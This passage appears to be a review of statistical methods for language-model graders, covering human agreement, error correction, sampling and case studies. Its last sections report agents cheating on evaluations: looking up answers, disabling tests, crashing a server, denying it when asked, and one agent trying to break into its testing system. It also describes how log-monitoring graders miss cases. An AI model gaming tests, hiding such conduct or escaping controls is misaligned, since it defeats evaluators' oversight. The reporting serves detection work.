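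ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded OpRaise, suggests that large gaps between AI and human marks could flag essays for a second human review. This is a cautious use of a grader, since people still decide the mark. But if the grader pulls marks towards the middle, many of the flags will fall on very good and very poor essays that people marked correctly. Measuring each gap against the usual gap at that mark would make the flags more useful.

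### The human ceiling

Defenders of automated grading point out that human markers also disagree, so a grader should not be expected to agree with people better than people agree with one another. That argument is reasonable, but it requires a measurement of human disagreement on the same items, which neither essay study has. According to OpRaise, agreement at Cambridge was close to what one would expect between two human markers, and agreement at the other two universities was lower, but that expectation is for the sector and does not come from these essays.

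Two people marked every student's paper in the computer science exams. Their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35 on the first exam and 5.13 out of about 65 on the second. Ten fixed pairs marked the first exam, and their average gaps ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. A validation with only one pair could therefore set the standard for a language-model grader far too high or too low.

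Graders and people also have to be compared against the same standard. Researchers often compare a grader with the average of two people, which is easier to match than a single person because some of the human error cancels. If each person's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, the difference between two people has standard deviation √2 σ, or 1.41σ. The difference between an equally noisy grader and the average of the two people has standard deviation √1.5 σ, or 1.22σ, so the grader would seem 13% better than a person even though it is equally accurate.

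On the computer vision exam, this lowers the fair standard from 2.61 points to about 2.26. Habibullah and colleagues make the correction directly, with a paired test that treats the grader as a third marker. If the two people give a student G₁ and G₂ and the grader gives A, then

d = ½(|A − G₁| + |A − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|.

A negative average of d means the grader differs from people less than people differ from each other. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average was −0.54 points, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.36. GPT-5.5 with a lenient prompt did about as well as a person, with an average d of −0.01, although its average error of 2.25 was smaller than the human gap of 2.61. Claude Opus 5 did significantly worse, with an average d of +1.13.

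A grader's marks can correlate more strongly with a human marker's than two human markers' do with each other. The two people's marks on this exam had a correlation of 0.87. If their errors are independent and about equally large, a grader that measured quality without error would have a correlation of √0.87, or about 0.93, with either of them. If two markers correlate at only 0.5, the limit is 0.71. A grader that only matches the correlation between the two markers is therefore about as reliable as one more marker.

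The level of disagreement between human markers is a fair standard for a grader when human judgement defines the correct mark and the markers are as qualified as the people the grader would replace. Where a correct answer exists independently of the markers, their disagreement is a poor excuse for the grader's errors. For example, if a program can check whether a student's code runs, a grader that gets this wrong 10% of the time isn't acceptable just because tired markers are wrong as often.

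A model can have the same average error as a human marker and still do more harm if its errors run in one direction, because they don't cancel out across the class. On the computer vision exam, each person marked about 57 of the 570 students, so one harsh marker would affect a tenth of the class, while a harsh model would affect every student. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may seem aligned because they have similar biases, in which case the human labels need checking as well.

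### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures leads directly to a decision about whether a grader can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal rule. The test requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items. For labels, it works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, compute the share of the other people who gave the same label as that person, and the share who gave the same label as the grader.
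2. Let g be the share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as the person does, and h the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether g is significantly greater than h − ε. The margin ε allows for the grader's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
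5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the grader matches the other markers better than the person does on 15 of 100 items, the person matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. The grader then does at least as well as the person on 80 items (g = 0.80), and the person does at least as well as the grader on 85 (h = 0.85). With a margin of 0.2, the grader wins (p is about 0.006), even though it did slightly worse than the person. With a margin of 0.1, it loses (p is about 0.2). The operator should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results.

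For nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. Passing means the grader represents the group of human markers about as well as one of its members does. It doesn't mean the verdicts are correct, and a grader could fail because it avoids a mistake most of the markers make.

The test also needs enough labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, too few to test the grader against individuals. The paper reports the average of g instead, which is informative but doesn't provide a decision.

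*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to data in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The grader passes if the fall is significantly smaller than a set margin, at the 5% level. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement for panels of a standard size. If people have an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

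Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and a calculation supports this. In a panel of three, a grader that assigned labels at random, in the right proportions, would agree only by chance in two of the three pairs, which would cut alpha by two thirds. If human alpha were 0.1, it would fall by only 0.067, which is within a margin of a tenth of the disagreement (0.09), so the random grader would pass given enough items.

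In their experiments, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Choosing among many configurations can make replacing human markers look even easier. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some probably passed by luck, so an operator should test the one it chooses again on new items.

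## Correcting totals for grader error

A grader that errs more often in one direction than the other produces a wrong total, and grading more items doesn't correct it. Suppose half of a large set of answers deserve to pass, and the grader passes 90% of those (its true positive rate) and fails 80% of the rest (its true negative rate). It then passes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 55%, of all answers. With 100 answers, the usual 95% interval around this figure runs from 45% to 65% and includes the true value of 50%. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 54% to 56% and excludes the true value, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for the grader's bias.

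Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a similar grader with 1,000 items per run. The usual 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few rates where wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel. Grader error also shrinks measured differences between pass rates. If a model's true pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the example grader's pass rates are 48% and 76%, a measured gain of 28 points instead of 40.

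### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true total. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the observed one, and TPR and TNR the true positive and true negative rates. The observed passes consist of good answers that the grader passes and bad answers that it fails to catch:

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

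Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders and estimate the two rates from human-labelled items. In the example, the estimator gives (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%.

The correction changes only the total. Among 10,000 answers, the grader wrongly passes 1,000 and wrongly fails 500. The formula lowers the pass count from 5,500 to 5,000 but doesn't identify the 1,500 wrong verdicts, so a student who failed by mistake still fails.

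### When the error rates change

The formula works only if the two rates still hold for the items being graded. Suppose the operator measures them with single-item grading, then switches to batches, and that this makes the grader more permissive. Putting a whole rubric in one call had that effect on one small model. If the rates become 0.95 and 0.70, the grader passes 62.5% of the answers. Correcting this with the old rates gives (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 61%, although the true rate is still 50%.

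Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error for any such change:

error = [θ(TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − θ)(TNR_old − TNR_new)] / (TPR_old + TNR_old − 1).

Here the numerator is 0.025 + 0.05. Batching therefore adds 7.5 points to the observed rate, and dividing by 0.70 turns them into 10.7.

Error rates can also differ between the models under test, even with the same grader and prompt. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three graders judged code patches from 35 agents, with software tests as the reference. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, accepted from 2% to 69% of an agent's failed patches, with a median of 40%, and rejected a median of 22% of the working ones. Suppose two agents each solve half their tasks, but the grader accepts 69% of one agent's failed patches and 2% of the other's. Correcting both scores with the medians would give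 about 88% and 0%.

These differences also favour strong agents. On the same tasks, the three graders accepted failed patches 21 to 26 percentage points more often from the better half of the agents than from the worse half.

Long logs may cause a similar problem. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-agent logs, which they didn't rerun. In it, three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of logs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length alone may not explain the drop, since long logs probably involve harder tasks. But correcting totals with error rates measured mostly on short logs would badly understate the success of an agent that takes many steps.

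### How uncertain the corrected total is

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's J. It equals the grader's pass rate on good items minus its pass rate on bad ones, so it has the same form as Mohammadi's paired discrimination. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate if J is 0.70, and ten points if J is 0.10. If J is zero, the grader passes good and bad items equally often, so its total contains no information about the true rate.

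The interval also has to include the uncertainty in the two rates. With n graded items, m₁ human-labelled good items and m₀ human-labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected total is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / J².

With 10,000 graded items and 100 labelled items of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is 50% ± 7.1 points. Grading a million more items would narrow it only to ± 7.0, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. If the operator ignored the grader and had people label 200 random items, the interval would be ± 6.9.

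Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, estimates from the labels alone had lower variance than corrected estimates from any of the seven graders. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for its corrected estimates to do better than the labels alone. The correction is most useful when an operator can reuse one set of labels for many totals, which requires the grader's error rates to stay the same.

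The estimate can even be impossible if one of the rates is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a grader that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the human-labelled sample included only three titles that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

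Instead of estimating two error rates, an operator can measure how far the grader's average is from the human average and subtract the difference. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023. The grader gives a verdict fᵢ to each of N items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. People then label a random sample of m of these items, giving labels yⱼ:

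estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/m) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

Suppose the grader passes 55% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and pass 108, while the grader passes 116 of the same 200. The average human-minus-grader difference is −8/200, or −4 points, so the corrected estimate is 51%. The human labels alone would have given 54%, because the sample happened to contain a higher share of good answers than the full set. PPI removes most of this sampling error by accounting for the grader's higher pass rate on the sample (58%) than on the full set (55%).

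The method is unbiased for any fixed grader, however inaccurate. Averaged over all possible random samples, the second term equals the human average minus the grader's average for all items, so adding the grader's average leaves only the human average. If batching raises the grader's pass rate to 62.5%, the average difference in a new sample becomes about −12.5 points, and the estimate stays near 50%.

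"Fixed" means the labels in the sample must not influence the grader. If the operator also used those labels to choose the prompt, the correction will probably be too small.

A weak grader adds noise, however. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (grader's average on all items − grader's average in the sample).

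With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to 10,000 graded items and 200 human labels, with a true pass rate of 50%.

| Method | 95% margin, rates 0.90 and 0.80 | 95% margin, rates 0.60 and 0.60 |
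|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 7.1 | ± 34 |
| PPI | ± 5.4 | ± 8.8 |
| PPI++ | ± 5.0 | ± 6.8 |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. For some combinations of grader and model pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by a standard calculation, so these graders seem to have added no precision.

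The number of human labels a grader can replace depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited graded items, PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an estimate from the labels alone. For the better grader in the table, ρ² is about 0.5, so PPI++ needs about half as many labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins about half the time, ρ² is only 0.13, and the grader reduces the number of labels needed by about 13%.

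### What each method assumes

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the labelled items and the new ones, but the share of good items can differ. PPI makes no assumption about error rates, but the labelled items must be a random sample of the items being totalled.

The difference matters when an operator reuses old labels. Suppose the labels come from a month when 50% of answers deserved to pass and the grader passed 55%. The next month, 80% deserve to pass, and the grader, with the same error rates, passes 76%. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 80%, whereas PPI with the old labels subtracts 5 points and gives 71%. If the grader changes, both methods can give wrong totals when they use old labels.

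A new random sample from each model or month is therefore safer when the operator has the resources for it. Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with four agents. Using a single pair of error rates for all the agents produced average errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. A method closely related to PPI, with human labels for a random sample of the agents' own logs, kept the average error below 0.3 points.

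Grader error can make the worse of two models look better, even after correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind on the uncorrected verdicts and 33.0 points behind after a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader's error rates differed between the models, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The overestimate may be due to which questions fell into the labelled sample.

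Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting any corrected comparison. Even if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, that isn't enough to justify using the same grader error rates for both models. On mathematics questions the interval did include zero, but the Rogan–Gladen correction still showed a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

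Like Rogan–Gladen, PPI doesn't repair individual verdicts. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if the human markers are too lenient, the corrected total will be too high.

### Finding rare faults

In safety tests and agent logs, a positive is usually a fault, and the main concern is the faults the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that people found in one set of conversations. Using Rogan–Gladen, the paper calculates that if a gate flags 10% of conversations, with a true positive rate between 0.18 and 0.22 and a true negative rate between 0.95 and 1, the real share of faulty conversations is between 29% and 56%.

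This range is only an illustration, because the true negative rate is assumed and the true positive rate counts recurring problems, whereas the formula needs the share of faulty conversations that the gate flags. In another set of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, so the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, even though people confirmed 23 defects.

A count of zero flags could still set an upper limit if the true positive rate were known. With no flags in 100 conversations, the 95% interval for the flag rate extends to 3.7%, so a true positive rate of 0.20 would limit the share of faulty conversations to about 18%. But the gate reacted only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule and did not use the grader's quality scores, so there was no reason to expect a stable true positive rate of 0.20.

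Someone therefore has to read conversations that the grader didn't flag. Since a simple random sample would contain few examples of a rare fault, operators can group the conversations by the grader's score and sample more heavily from the groups where faults are likely. Karjus (2026) explains in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* that every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection so that the results can be weighted.

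Suppose a grader gives 500 of 10,000 logs a high suspicion score and the other 9,500 a low one. People review 100 logs from each band and find 40 faulty ones in the high band and one in the low band. The estimated total is 500 × 0.40 + 9,500 × 0.01, or 295 faulty logs (about 3%). The unweighted share of faulty logs among those reviewed is 20.5%, which describes only the sample.

The low band is still the weak point. The 95% interval for one fault in 100 logs runs from about 0.02% to 5.4%, so the low band could contain anything from a handful of faulty logs to about 500. Reviewing more low-scoring logs gives a better estimate of the total, whereas reviewing more high-scoring ones finds more faults. If the observed shares are right, the choices for 200 reviews are roughly as follows:

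| Logs reviewed | Faults found | 95% margin for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 6 | ± 2.3 points |
| 100 high, 100 low | 41 | ± 1.9 |
| 41 high, 159 low | 18 | ± 1.6 |

In the last row, the number of reviews in each band is proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of its human labels, which minimises the margin. The operator has to estimate these standard deviations from a small pilot sample.

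The estimate can be valid even if the scores are inaccurate. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for bands based on a model's reported confidence, random sampling within each band and the weights make the estimate valid. Poor scores only make it less precise. Leaving out a band is a more serious problem. The audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 runs, all of which benchmarks had recorded as failures, so it can find successes wrongly marked as failures but not the reverse.

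Operators who review a few items each day also need an interval that accounts for repeated checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 sequences of up to 3,000 episodes and recalculated the usual 95% interval after every episode. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the sequences. A confidence sequence, which is an interval designed for continuous monitoring, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider. With a confidence sequence, operators can stop reviewing at any time, provided the agent stays the same and its tasks are independent random draws.

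## Records from graders in daily use

Researchers often plant faults or choose items that contain them, so faults are common in many experiments. In daily use, faults can be so rare that most of an accurate grader's flags are wrong. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, 100 of which have a serious fault, and a grader catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the sound messages. That is 9,999 false flags, so about 1% of the grader's 10,099 flags are right.

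If π is the share of messages with a fault (the positives here) and FPR is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

The grader in the example already catches every fault, so only a lower false-alarm rate can raise the share of its flags that are right. For half of the flags to be right, the grader could wrongly flag only about one sound message in 10,000. To show that a grader is that accurate, an operator would need to test it on about 37,000 sound messages with no false alarms. Reading all 10,099 flagged messages instead would take about 337 hours at two minutes each.

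### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool's AI tools for schools handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 language-model graders that check the AI's replies. Each looks for one kind of fault, such as a mishandled crisis, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The graders run after the conversation, and analysts read the flags to decide whether the product needs a change. A separate system alerts teachers in real time.

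False alarms came to take up most of the analysts' work. In six months, the graders made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second model did not confirm 94% of those failures, but it could also be wrong, so 94% is only a rough estimate of the share that were false alarms. In a separate incident, a provider upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate to find out that the grader had changed and the replies had not, which regrading an anchor set would have shown quickly.

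MagicSchool responded by using unanimous panels, choosing a model for each grader separately, and softening its rubrics. A unanimous panel applies the same model and rubric to a reply up to five times and flags the reply only if it fails every time. The program makes the calls one after another and stops at the first pass. Most replies pass on the first call, so a panel averages only slightly more than one call. Replies with mixed verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list.

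Panels remove only some false alarms, because much of a grader's error repeats from call to call. When MagicSchool switched three of its graders from one call to three without changing the rubrics, flags fell by only about 40% on average. If the calls erred independently, panels would remove nearly all false alarms, since a grader that wrongly fails 1% of sound replies would fail the same one three times in a row only once in a million.

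A panel that flags a fault only when every call agrees can also miss real faults. If each call catches a certain fault 90% of the time and the calls are independent, a panel of three flags it 73% of the time and a panel of five 59%. This rule therefore suits operators who worry more about false alarms than about misses. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) instead requires every member of a committee of different models to approve a piece of database code before it is accepted, which makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong rejections more common.

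The team chose the model and the panel size together for each grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgements of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on checks of mathematics and structure. Twelve graders used Sonnet, eight used GPT-5.4 and one used Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Many of the graders read only the reply, without the user's request or the earlier conversation. This saved more money than any change in panel size, but these graders miss any fault that can't be seen from the reply alone.

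Under the softened rubrics, a grader fails a reply only for a clear fault. Depending on the grader, it must pass anything that is a judgement call, ignore an isolated lapse, or judge the reply as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist. Failing a reply for any one item inflates false alarms in the same way as splitting a log into chunks. Under the old rubric on flattery, the grader could fail a reply for three phrases of praise, even if the reply also corrected the student's work. Under the new one, it can do so only if there are at least five in a short span and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

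Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics caused most of the effect, although they didn't test the three changes separately. Five graders use only one call, so panels can't explain their results. One of these checks reading level, and its flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

The team measured the overall effect on 2,482 invented requests designed to provoke mistakes, each answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

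| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags from all graders | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The graders found more real faults with 99% fewer false alarms. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team chose its configurations using these same replies. The team also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. Softer rubrics also count fewer things as faults, so if the reviewers judged the old flags by the new definitions, some flags that were right under the old rubrics would count as false alarms.

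The 49% precision doesn't apply to real conversations. After the changes, the 21 graders together raised 45 false flags on 2,482 replies, or about 18 per thousand. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 18,000 false flags. Most real messages are probably easier to judge than requests written to provoke failures, so the actual rate should be much lower. That would raise precision, but faults are also rarer in real conversations, which would lower it.

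The team tested whether the graders still caught serious faults by putting together 570 replies that each had an obvious one, with 12 to 79 replies for each grader. After the changes, every grader caught all of its cases, whereas one had missed 27% before. When a panel must be unanimous to flag a reply, adding calls can only remove flags, so this improvement must come from the new models or from the parts of the rubrics that the team had made stricter. For the grader with 12 cases, the 95% interval for the true positive rate still extends down to 73.5%.

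Those results are little guide to how often the graders miss faults in real traffic. The team dropped every case that people considered borderline or on which people and model graders disagreed, and those were the cases a grader was most likely to miss. It also rejected configurations that missed severe cases, so the perfect score was partly a result of selection. One rejected configuration had passed a reply that ignored a student's distress and dealt only with the schoolwork. MagicSchool had earlier tested its graders on random samples of real conversations, but these contained too few real faults to affect the results. It relies on user reports for new kinds of faults.

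Five more graders never became usable. They had to check a reply against all the instructions that applied in a conversation, and their best versions still flagged 2% to 21% of the test replies. The team now favours a separate grader for each of the most important instructions. That preference fits the evidence that some models do worse with many criteria in one call. But the instructions also changed from one conversation to the next, which may have caused as much trouble as their number.

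### Appeals against test scores in Texas

When people can contest a grade, their appeals may reveal errors that the operator didn't look for. The STAAR tests in Texas schools have produced tens of thousands of appeals. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a scoring engine with a separate model for each question, trained on answers that people had already scored. Each model predicts the human score from features of the writing, such as grammar and sentence variety, and from features of its meaning. The engine isn't a language model that reads a rubric and writes a verdict. State officials still distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The engine's accuracy is therefore no evidence about language-model graders, but the appeals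 illustrate what contested grades can reveal about any grader.

The engine scores every answer, and people then score at least a quarter of them, including a random tenth, some unusual answers, and answers the engine scored with low confidence. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the human score replaces the engine's. A school district can ask for a new human score, but it pays a fee, now $50 per test, if the score stays the same. Rescoring can raise a score but can't lower it, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

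Districts contested 64,489 scores from the spring 2026 reading tests, almost three times the 21,620 contested the year before. The state raised more than 13,300 of them, or about 21%. The engine had given 58% of the raised scores and people had given 42%.

That split doesn't show whether the engine or the human scorers made more mistakes. In 2024, human scorers gave the final score on about 28% of the answers. If the share was similar in 2026, a human score was almost twice as likely as an engine score to be raised. But human scorers receive the answers that are hardest to score automatically, and districts choose which scores to contest, so this comparison is unfair to the human scorers.

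The fee discourages districts from sending in weak cases, and they have no reason to contest a score that is too generous. The figures in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) suggest that success rates depend heavily on what each district sends in. In Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 144 of 597 contested scores changed, including 29% of those in grades 3 to 8 but only 8% of those in high-school English. Northside sent in 60 tests from one school, and three reached a higher performance level. Somerset sent in four, and three scores went up. North East sent in none because it expected no benefit.

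The success rate of appeals also can't show whether scoring improved. It was about 28% in mid-2025, with some requests still open, and 21% in 2026. But by 2026 the state was automatically rescoring essays from students within one point of the next performance level, and Somerset found that most of the answers its schools wanted to contest had already been through this process. The remaining appeals may have been weaker cases.

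Dividing the number of raised scores by the number of tests doesn't give an error rate either, because it leaves out wrong scores that nobody contested. More than 3.2 million students took the tests, so the 13,300 raised scores are about 0.4% of the total. If 2% of the uncontested scores were also too low, about 76,000 scores, or 2.4%, would be too low, and the appeal figures would be the same. That count would still leave out scores that are too high.

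Some of the scores that were raised may not have been wrong, because essay scorers often disagree by chance. If two equally good scorers disagree on 40% of a set of essays, and each gives the higher score in half of those cases, the second score will be higher for 20% of the essays. A rule that keeps only the increases would count all of these as corrections.

Another Texas review avoided self-selection because the agency chose which exams to review. Experts re-examined short typed answers, such as a word or a number, on more than 1.6 million exams and raised about 27,200 scores, or 1.7% of the exams reviewed, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). This review couldn't lower scores either. The engine had scored none of these answers.

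People also score a random tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's score. These scores are better evidence about the engine than appeals are, because nobody picked the answers for being doubtful. Appeals are more useful for showing the operator where to look for more errors, as when many successful ones concern the same question or kind of answer.

### Searching agents' logs at two government institutes

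The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its UK counterpart, AISI, test what AI models can do. An agent may pass a test by cheating, for instance by looking up the answer online, so both institutes use language models to search their logs for it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the following procedure:

1. A grader reads the log together with the agent's result, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples, and has a category for anything else.
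2. For each suspected case, the grader gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
3. Three different models do this, and a program combines their scores.
4. A case counts as a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Averaging the graders' confidence scores misses fewer cases than requiring every grader to agree. Scores of 9, 4 and 3 average 5.3, so one confident grader can bring a case to a person's attention.

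CAISI deliberately designed its graders to flag too much at first. Some flagged every internet search, and people then read the flagged logs and narrowed the rubric. A grader that flags too little at the start could miss a whole kind of cheating, and nobody would then read the logs that contain it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains why the graders receive so much context. They had difficulty determining from a log whether the agent had passed, and they misclassified legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI supplied the intended ones. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms.

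Hamin and Edelman, who built the system with colleagues at CAISI, report these results:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
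| CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o sent a server endless random data until the server stopped responding. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded.

People could check all the reported cases because the volume was small. For SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had about 2,490 logs, from five models and 498 tasks, and confirmed that seven passes were due to cheating. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the other logs would have added only about 25 false alarms.

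AISI used a language model to search the logs of its cybersecurity tests. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined had tried to cheat in some runs. Asking the models about the cheating was a poor substitute for reading the logs, because they didn't reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

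Both institutes call their figures lower bounds because the graders may have missed cases. This is right for CAISI's table, since people confirmed the cases in it. AISI revised its grader several times to reduce false alarms, but any that remain inflate its figures, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

AISI also estimated how many cases its grader misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found, but it doesn't state the result. Such an estimate is probably too low, because people tend to find the obvious cases. For its published capability results, AISI also reads the logs by hand. It knows of no model that cheated without being caught, but it would be unlikely to know if one had.

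Dubois and colleagues advise operators to read a sample of the logs that the grader didn't flag. When cheating is this rare, many missed cases could remain even if the sample contains none. If people read 300 random logs from the SWE-bench runs without a confirmed case and found no cheating, the 95% interval would still allow for about 30 missed cases, four times as many as CAISI confirmed.

A grader can also miss faults because the rubric defines them too narrowly. Dubois and colleagues built a grader to find refusals in cybersecurity tests, and it reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 logs that a researcher had labelled. While reviewing these results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they added this behaviour to the definition. The high score mainly showed that the grader and the researcher applied the same definition.

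### What daily use adds to experiments

Operating records contain events that nobody would have thought to test. One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the testing system. The attempt set off a security alert that doesn't depend on a grader. MagicSchool's sudden drop in pass rates was also unplanned. These records also show how much human time the flags take up, which a benchmark with planted faults can't measure because it depends on the real mix of cases.

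These records are much weaker evidence about causes. MagicSchool changed models, rubrics and panels at the same time, and Texas changed its rescoring rules while the number of appeals was rising. None of these operators reports grading the same items both singly and in batches, or with both full and shortened text, so their records can't be used to check the experiments on those questions. Dubois and colleagues still list the effect of log length and the variation between repeated runs as open questions. Outsiders also can't repeat MagicSchool's tests, because the company keeps its full rubrics and its set of severe cases private.

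An operator could fill part of this gap during normal work by grading 1,000 random items a month both singly and in their usual batches. If 13% of the decisions differed, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. The operator would need human labels only to find out which of two differing verdicts was right.
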